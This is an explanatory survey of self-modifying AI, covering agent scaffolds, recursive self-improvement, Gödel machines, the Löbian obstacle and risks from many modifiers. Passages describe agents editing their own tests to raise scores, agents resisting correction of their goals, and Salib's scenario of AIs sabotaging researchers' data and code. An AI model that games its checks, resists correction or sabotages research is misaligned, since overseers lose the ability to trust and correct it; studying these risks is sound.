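# Self-modifying AI systems, and AI code that many people and AIs can change

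## What it means for an AI system to change its own code

A self-modifying AI system changes part of the software or the model it runs on, and the change lasts beyond the task at hand. The idea dates back to the 1950s, but for most of that time it was limited to theory and a few laboratory programs. Some forms are now ordinary engineering. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit software with little step-by-step instruction, can edit the software they run on. AI companies use them to build their next models. People outside those companies also alter AI models and agent software that others have published, sometimes using their own agents.

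Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that the field uses the same family of words for a model that rereads its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. The first step in telling such cases apart is to ask which part of the system changes.

### The parts of an AI system

Most current agents consist of a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a program around it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", also called a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold builds the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, runs a tool if the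 answer asks for one, feeds the result back in and repeats this until the task is done.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the same thing in symbols. An agent at time t is a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which contains prompts (p), memory (m), tools (T) and control logic (g), the rules about what runs when and what the agent may not do. Ren and colleagues separate both from the temporary state of a task, which includes the conversation so far, half-finished plans and working notes. An agent that spots a mistake and rewrites its answer has changed only this temporary state, which disappears when the task ends. If it writes the lesson into a memory file that it will read next week, it has changed m and so has modified itself. Some cases fall in between, such as methods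 that adjust a model's weights for one session only.

Two other parts, the training code and the tests, are outside the running agent. The training code is ordinary software that prepares data and sets the weights. The tests score the result, using automatic checks, a second model acting as judge, or human raters.

| Part | Who can change it | How quickly | How visible the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
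| Weights | Anyone who holds a copy and enough computing power: the developer, or the public in the case of an open-weight model | Hours for a small adjustment, months for a new large model | Hardly at all: a comparison of two versions yields a mass of different numbers, and people learn what changed mainly by testing behaviour |
| Training code | The developer's staff and their agents; anyone, if the developer has published it | Minutes to edit, but the effect appears only after a training run | The code is readable, its effect on the weights is not |
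| Scaffold | Whoever runs the agent, and the agent itself if it has permission to write to those files | Seconds or minutes, with effect from the next run | Readable line by line; prompts and memory are often in plain English |
| Tests | The developer, the maintainers of a public test, and an agent with write access | Minutes | Readable when the test is a program; a model acting as judge is as opaque as any other model |

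Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slow, costly and global in their effects, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. Reading a scaffold change is not quite enough to understand it, though. Anyone can read a new line in a prompt that tells an agent to be more persistent, but the line's effect depends on the weights, so it is hard to know what the agent will do without running it.

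The tests matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, because they determine what counts as an improvement. Chen and colleagues rank the signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's own assessment of its work. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the signal is strong. For example, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program in 1983, EURISKO, that stored its problem-solving rules as code it could rewrite. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. An agent that can edit its own tests has a worse problem, because it can raise its score without getting better at anything.

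### One change from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent changes files by rewriting each one in full. This is slow on a long file, and the model sometimes drops a few lines. Someone gives the agent the records of its failed tasks and asks it to fix the cause. The agent writes a new editing tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

The agent's code lives in a repository, a shared store of a program's current and earlier versions. The agent works on a copy inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps a program from reaching other files or machines, as long as the sandbox has no gaps. There it runs the project's own tests and may also run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare versions. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a well-known benchmark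 called SWE-bench. In it, a model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a code change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests.

If the score goes up, the agent submits a proposed change that lists the lines it would remove, the lines it would add and the reason for the change. A maintainer, a person with authority over the repository, then reviews the proposal and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. Another AI system may review it too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged.

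Merging a change means accepting it into the shared version. The next time the agent starts from that version, it has the new tool, and so does every other agent that uses the same repository. If the tool proves faulty, the maintainers can return to an earlier version. If they reject the change, anyone can still merge it into a fork, a separate copy of the repository that is developed independently, as long as the software is public and its licence allows this.

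The model's weights don't change in this example, so the same model writes the new tool and uses it. The reviewer has perhaps forty lines to read and can check them for specific problems, such as whether the tool also lets the agent write to the folder that holds the tests. If it does, the higher benchmark score is very little evidence that the agent has improved.

### Three situations under one name

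The agent with the new editing tool edits its own scaffold while its model stays fixed. In the notation above, Σ changes and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent, works this way. Scaffold edits take effect quickly, and Ren and colleagues note that such edits can substantially change an agent's behaviour. How much an agent can improve through scaffold changes alone is an empirical question.

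When an AI model writes code for its successor inside a company, the model itself does not change. Its work goes into training code, data and tests, and a training run then produces a different model. Anthropic tests a small version of this with every model it releases, by giving the model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The word "self" applies only loosely here. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives it a purely structural meaning, that the process of improvement refers back to itself. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but people remain involved in AI development at many points. At OpenAI, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether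 to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Outside people and agents who alter published models and software have no such chain of decisions above them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on new data, combine it with another model or put it in a new scaffold, then publish the result for others to alter. The original developer can keep a change out of its own repository but has no practical way to recall the copies. Much of this activity is a person changing a model, which is not self-modification. The distinction is less clear when the person gives the job to an agent that runs on a copy of the same model.

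In each of these settings, it also matters who approves a change. Chen and colleagues distinguish "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person reviews each change, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which an automatic signal selects improvements while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a third category, the closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall into the human-on-the-loop category. However, the survey is a sample that leans towards recent work, and Chen and colleagues note that outsiders know what the leading companies do only from what those companies publish. The survey may well be missing the most advanced cases.

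### Good's argument and the meanings of recursive self-improvement

Much of the interest in self-modifying AI goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician and contemporary of Alan Turing. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) said that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. The best-known version of the argument is in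 *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis by Chalmers, takes its basic argument from there. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He had also acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

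The process that Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people disagree about how much of it has to exist before the name applies. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others mean AI that pursues that improvement fully autonomously. There is little doubt that RSI in the looser sense already exists. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist quoted in the article, says that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, uses the term automated AI research and development, which it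 defines as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D", with full automation at the far end of the scale.

Other definitions require a loop. *From AGI to ASI* says the improved systems must go on to speed up research further, whether through better code and designs, data, or groups of agents that divide the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says such a loop can include people, agents and automated tests. It also cautions, rightly it seems, that a rising share of work done by AI does not prove there is a sustained loop, and that a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. The paper uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for AI systems that do most of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction.

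A stricter test is whether a system has become better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in 2015. The lowest level is plain self-modification, which need not improve anything; some computer viruses rewrite their own code. Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI raises the system's ability to improve, and the paper judges that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. Chen and colleagues draw their main boundary between "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the standard.

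Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) most strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", the company writes. OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree, distinguishing "progress toward RSI" from "full RSI", and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes it as seeing "early signs" in today's systems. The two companies disagree mostly about the definition rather than the facts, since both describe models that carry out a growing part of the research while people choose its goals.

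The most useful meaning is a middle one, in which self-modification makes the system better at making further improvements. The new file-editing tool qualifies in a small way, because the agent will use it for the next edit to its own scaffold. A prompt that only improved the agent's French would not qualify. Self-modification in this sense doesn't imply that the gains keep growing, since the agent might benefit once from a better editor and never again from the same source.

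### Speed, direction and oversight

This raises two questions: how do such changes affect the speed and direction of AI development, and who can check them?

Toner and colleagues found both concerns among their workshop's participants, who were deeply split over speed. One group expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that levels off early. Neither group could easily persuade the other with evidence, because when AI still does a task badly, the first sees a software problem that will be fixed and the second sees a lasting bottleneck. Direction is even harder to measure than speed, and it depends on who sets the goals, whether that is the staff of a single company or thousands of people and AIs who modify the code without knowing of one another.

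People could in principle check every contribution that an AI system makes to AI research. But Toner and colleagues observe that researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's systems produce, and that more automation would probably leave fewer results in a form people can read and less time to read them. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck in its own work. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers or let AI systems do more of the reviewing, and competition favours the last. With published models and software, the difficulty begins before review, because nobody can see all the changes.

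## Theories of a program that rewrites itself

People cannot review every change that an AI system might make to itself, so theorists have asked whether the system could prove that a change is good before making it. Anyone could then check the proof mechanically. Most of this theory is about idealised agents that reason by strict logic or maximise a precisely defined quantity, unlike today's language-model agents. It is useful mainly for finding out which guarantees are possible in principle and what they would require.

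### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave the best-known design, a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two subroutines. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements it may assume without proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The utility function also accounts for the computing resources the machine uses, including those used to search for proofs.

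The proof searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would replace some or all of the machine's software, possibly including the proof searcher. It then tries to prove a statement of this form:

u(run switchprog now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs switchprog. Otherwise it leaves its code alone and tries other candidates and other proofs.

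The right-hand side includes the value of the chance that further searching will turn up a better rewrite. This let Schmidhuber prove that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. The rewrite is optimal only relative to u, the axioms and the initial search method, so it isn't necessarily the best one imaginable. The same proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on everything the new code goes on to do, including how it changes itself.

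Some of these proofs are short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the change will save more time over a long lifetime than it takes to install, without calculating the utility of making the change or of leaving the code alone.

Outside such simple cases, proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Time is a more practical limit. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them according to each program's prior probability P. Its running time is at worst proportional to that of a fast proof-writing program, but the constant is 1/P. With ten possible instructions, a program twenty instructions long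 has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as the program itself. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

The hardest part is probably writing the axioms. To prove that a new file-editing tool raises its expected utility, the coding agent that writes the tool would need true statements about which bug reports people will send and how a model with billions of weights will respond to the tool's description. Nobody knows how to write these down in a usable form. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can use the axioms of probability and reason about expected reward, and that if a rewrite's value has no proof, people cannot do much either. That last claim doesn't fit engineering, where people adopt unproved improvements every day because they pass tests. Schmidhuber's earlier learning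 systems did something similar by undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster reward, and more recent coding agents also rely on tests instead of proofs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns non-trivial properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason why no program could ever verify another, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

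No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever sends a delete command. If one existed, we could take any program P and write a new program that runs P, ignores P's output, and then sends a delete command. The new program would send the command if and only if P finishes, so the checker would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

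People can still verify particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a five-line program that adds two numbers never sends a delete command. Verification tools work within the theorem's limits by returning "unknown" for some programs, or by accepting only programs in a form they can analyse. Schmidhuber makes the related point that the theorem covers infinite domains, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. Engineers can therefore build a validation gate, a rule that lets a changed version run only if it passes a specified check, and require a proof as that check. Such a gate will reject some good changes because nobody found a proof for them.

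In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that when software can inspect and modify itself, every modification should carry a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though its code can change. Amin thinks the idea deserves another look because of progress in verification and in large language models. Finding a proof is hard but checking one is quick, so an unreliable model could write the proofs, as long as the checker is sound and the model can't alter it. Somebody still has to state the property formally, which is feasible for "never writes to the folder that holds the tests" but not currently for "remains honest".

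### The Löbian obstacle

Even with good axioms, an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor that relies on proof in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They modelled self-modification as an agent that approves the construction of a very similar agent, which then approves another, repeating like tiles on a floor.

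Suppose that agent A takes an action only when it can prove in a logic, T, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A has not foreseen. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the general form of this problem, in which an agent has to reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. A therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. Since A also reasons in T, it would have to prove this guarantee within T itself.

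In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Then:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, T can also prove that it does so, and φ follows from these two facts. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Together these give □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, and φ follows as before.

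*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. If T trusted itself about every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. A can still trust B in particular cases, by checking B's proof that a specific action is safe, but it can't approve all of B's actions in advance.

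The obstacle matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every later version of a program. It doesn't stop a present-day coding agent, which edits its scaffold without proving anything. It does affect a Gödel machine when a rewrite installs a new proof searcher that controls further rewrites, because the machine would have to show that the new searcher's proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

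One of several partial solutions is to give the successor a weaker logic. An agent whose logic contains T, plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can extend the same trust only to something weaker still, so the logic weakens with each generation, which is a drawback for a program meant to improve itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only the particular conclusions it receives. In a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. The problem becomes much harder once the successor can act.

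Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about their own reasoning. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

The agent could also act without requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises a similar hope for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that forms estimates from arguments short of proof and revises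 them when given better arguments. Such an estimator might reasonably change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, before it is given the argument.

This kind of trust is weaker than proof, though, and the difference grows with the length of the lineage, the chain of versions descended from an original program. If each version has an independent 1% chance of approving a flawed successor, the chance of getting through a hundred generations without a mistake is about 37%.

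### Whether an agent would keep its goals

A proof that a rewrite serves a goal doesn't settle whether the agent would keep that goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. The Gödel machine has a version of this protection built in, since it may change its own utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

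Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that Omohundro's claim holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. In their example, an agent that earns reward for winning at chess discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board.

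A made-up example shows how different agents would respond. An agent has ten games ahead of it, and its present utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It would win six games if it kept its present goal, but only one if it no longer cared about winning.

| Kind of agent | How it judges the rewrite | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
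| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, on the assumption that it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may rewrite its goal by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent worries Everitt and colleagues most. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and it might be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent could ruin itself by accident, as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code while playing the same moves.

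That protects the realistic agent's goal, but its designers don't always want the goal protected. If they gave it the wrong goal and tried to correct it, the agent would resist. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it receives high reward without winning. Tampering changes what the agent observes but not its utility function. An agent that edits its own tests to raise its score does much the same thing.

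In the model, the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. Language-model agents don't, and they have no utility function that anyone can inspect, so it is hard to say which row of the table fits them.

### Salib's argument against self-improvement

An agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to be careful about a modification if it can't tell how the change will affect those goals. Good touched on this concern with his selfish machine, and Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, developed it into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Salib argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply just as well to an AI that might create one. High ability is compatible with any goal, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Alignment, which here means making the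 new system's goals match its maker's, is hard for people and AIs alike. This argument opposes the usual view that a capable AI would improve itself whenever it could because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and the argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings.

Giving a successor the same goal doesn't ensure that it will serve the original AI's goal. If an AI earns reward only for the paper clips it makes itself, and gives its successor the same rule, the two will compete for metal. The AI could instead retrain itself on the same reward, but training can still produce a different goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with the reward in training instead of what its designers meant to reward. The original AI might have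 learned to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes, while its retrained version might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that. The new version would make more paper clips, but it would fail by the old version's standard because it no longer bends metal.

Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests with keys. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. To avoid such surprises, an AI would have to find its own learned goals and copy them exactly, but those goals are spread across billions of weights.

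Salib argues that whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to do so, to recognize the risk, and to align the improved AI with its current goals.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it is able to improve | Low |
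| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a time, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require the one before it. To see the risk, a system has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable version might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same understanding plus advanced skill in machine learning. Building a capable AI with the right goals is a special case of building a capable AI. People fit the pattern too, since most can follow the argument about risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off around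 human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that it would be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, since people would then probably solve alignment soon.

The first step in this ranking is weaker than it looks, because a system that tries random changes and keeps the ones that score well needs no understanding of its own goals. Salib allows for this, but expects it to work less reliably than directed research. He also sets aside narrow systems that lack awareness of their own situation and that people might use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. The models that now write most of the code Anthropic merges fall somewhere between these systems and Salib's self-directed agents. They are not narrow, but they do this work because people assign it to them. Salib reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, but being able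 to explain it doesn't mean a model will act on it.

### Replies to Salib

One objection is that an AI can become more capable without retraining itself. It could move to faster processors, add memory, use a calculator or a search engine, or run extra copies that shut down when a task ends. It could also make deeper changes gradually, testing each one and keeping a backup. People often improve themselves in limited ways, through practice or medication, without much fear that their values will change.

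Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, but he thinks it might take steps that people could easily notice, perhaps even building a semiconductor factory. A very large gain in speed could also change a system's priorities. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, any copies it makes would be competitors, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. He argues that an AI whose goals had changed would not choose to restore a backup, because it would want to keep its new goals. He also doubts that the safest changes would bring the dramatic gains that people worry about.

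The answer on backups is right about an agent that keeps its own, but somebody else can keep them. A new version can't refuse a rollback to an earlier version if the rollback is carried out by a person or separate program it doesn't control. That person or program can also test the new version in a sandbox before it takes over. Changes to tools are safer because they don't alter the weights, or whatever goals training put there. They can still do harm, since an agent's instructions are often in its prompt or memory, and small changes can add up if each version is compared only with the one before. Even so, the replies narrow Salib's argument a good deal, because it gives an AI much less reason to turn down a better editing tool than to avoid retraining itself.

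Competition could override an AI's caution, as it often does with people. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate better than people because they could show one another their code, and exact copies could predict each other's behavior. They might prevent people from building more capable AI, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. This would not be reassuring, because developers would be running systems that sabotage their work. Cooperation would be easiest while only a few AIs can improve themselves, and Salib acknowledges that it could break down as people build more of them.

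## Arguments about many independent people and AIs changing the same software

The theory of self-modification is mostly about one agent deciding whether to change itself. But many people, organisations and AI agents change published models and agent software, and these modifiers mostly decide alone. Some people conclude that one of them is bound to release something harmful, while others conclude that so many modifiers will catch one another's mistakes. Both arguments use the same probabilistic reasoning and depend on how independent the modifiers are.

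### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one person who thought it harmless for rabbits to spread and ruin large areas of farmland.

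The simplest version of the arithmetic gives each of n modifiers the same independent chance, p, of releasing a harmful change. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, P is about 10% for ten modifiers, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred, even though no individual is more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues also explain where p comes from. In their model, everyone means well and makes a change only if it seems to do more good than harm, but each person's estimate contains a random error. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking the change for a good one, and the chance that at least one of five people makes it is 58%. A p of 1% corresponds to a harm of about 2.3 standard deviations. The curse is therefore strongest for changes that are mildly bad or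 hard to evaluate, as many edits to an agent's prompts and tools are. The model leaves out malicious modifiers, who would add to the risk.

If the five people held a majority vote and kept to the result, the 58% would fall to about 3%. A repository with several maintainers can work a little like this, but anyone outvoted can still make the change in a fork. In another remedy, which needs no communication, each person asks what the change is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and so demands stronger evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues along these lines that the curse does not apply to all agents as such. That is right in principle, but to make this correction, each person usually has to guess how many others could act, and someone who has just downloaded an open-weight model has little basis for guessing.

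Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour caution, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this point. The formula applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so if 99 out of 100 modifiers overlook a useful change, the last one can still make it. A lot therefore depends on whether people can undo the bad changes. They can usually roll back a faulty editing tool, but a harmful model may survive in copies that nobody can withdraw.

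### Modifiers who share a model

The 63% figure applies when the hundred modifiers make independent judgments. If they all rely on one AI model to write and check their changes, they may all make the same mistake. The table shows what happens if modifiers in a group always fail together, with p still at 1%.

| A hundred modifiers | Chance of at least one harmful release | Average number of harmful releases when there are any |
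|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| Ten groups of ten, each with its own model | 10% | 10 |
| One model for everyone | 1% | 100 |

Every row has the same expected number of harmful releases, which is one. Sharing a model makes failures rarer but simultaneous, which is probably worse for recovery. When one derivative fails, its users can move to another, and investigators can compare it with versions that still work. Neither is possible if every derivative has the same fault.

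Real modifiers fall somewhere between the rows, and experiments on code give some idea where. Their design goes back to a 1986 study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. Their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs shared one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains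 them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, largely because it removed the effect of one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting did little about the shared mistake, so the 95th percentile only fell from 429 failures to 419.

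*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24% if all five came from one model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which are also the cases a reviewer is most likely to miss. Many of the models were small or fairly old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

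Forecasting experiments support the same conclusion. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same events would surprise even excellent forecasters working independently, so their errors would also be correlated.

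Each person or AI changing the software has little individual reason to avoid shared blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off through correlated failures. Similarly, if ten thousand developers each make the sensible choice of the best available coding model, they end up with the same blind spots.

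### The case for many modifiers

The programmer Eric Raymond argued in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough users, testers and programmers, someone will notice almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious. He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

The formula for the curse also supports this. If each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of noticing a harmful change, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of a hundred reviewers will notice it. Again, the reviewers have to be independent, and a hundred reviewing agents that run on one model may be only slightly better than one. Reviewers also have to actually read the changes. Zhou, Chen and Mockus (2017) give the example of a Linux maintainer whose load was 487 proposed changes in two weeks, about 35 a day,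 and warn that the load may get worse as a project attracts more contributors.

Varied designs can also help. An attack or bug that affects one scaffold may not affect another, and Nogueira and colleagues found that a mix of models gained more from voting than copies of one model did. But variety can bring in worse programs. In their tests, even the strongest pair of models did slightly worse than the better model in that pair did alone.

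Another argument for open modification is that it keeps a few companies from having too much power. If only they can alter the most capable models, they decide what the models will refuse, whom the models serve and which languages the models handle well. Outsiders who can alter a model have some independence from its developer, and can look for faults that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. The staff of the *Progressive*, a magazine that worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, made a similar case. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. As this example shows, the argument is hard to settle because publication can weaken a monopoly and help dangerous people at the same time, and a person who cares most about one of these effects may not be persuaded by evidence about the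 other. Even with open modification, whoever pays to train a base model keeps a good deal of power, because most modifiers still depend on a model that somebody else trained.

### What the Linux kernel data show

The software engineer Fred Brooks gave the best-known reason to doubt that more programmers are better, which is that the number of pairs who may need to coordinate grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *Beyond Brooks's Law* describes Linux as a puzzle for this view, because a project with thousands of contributors should have been an unstable mess, and Linux was not.

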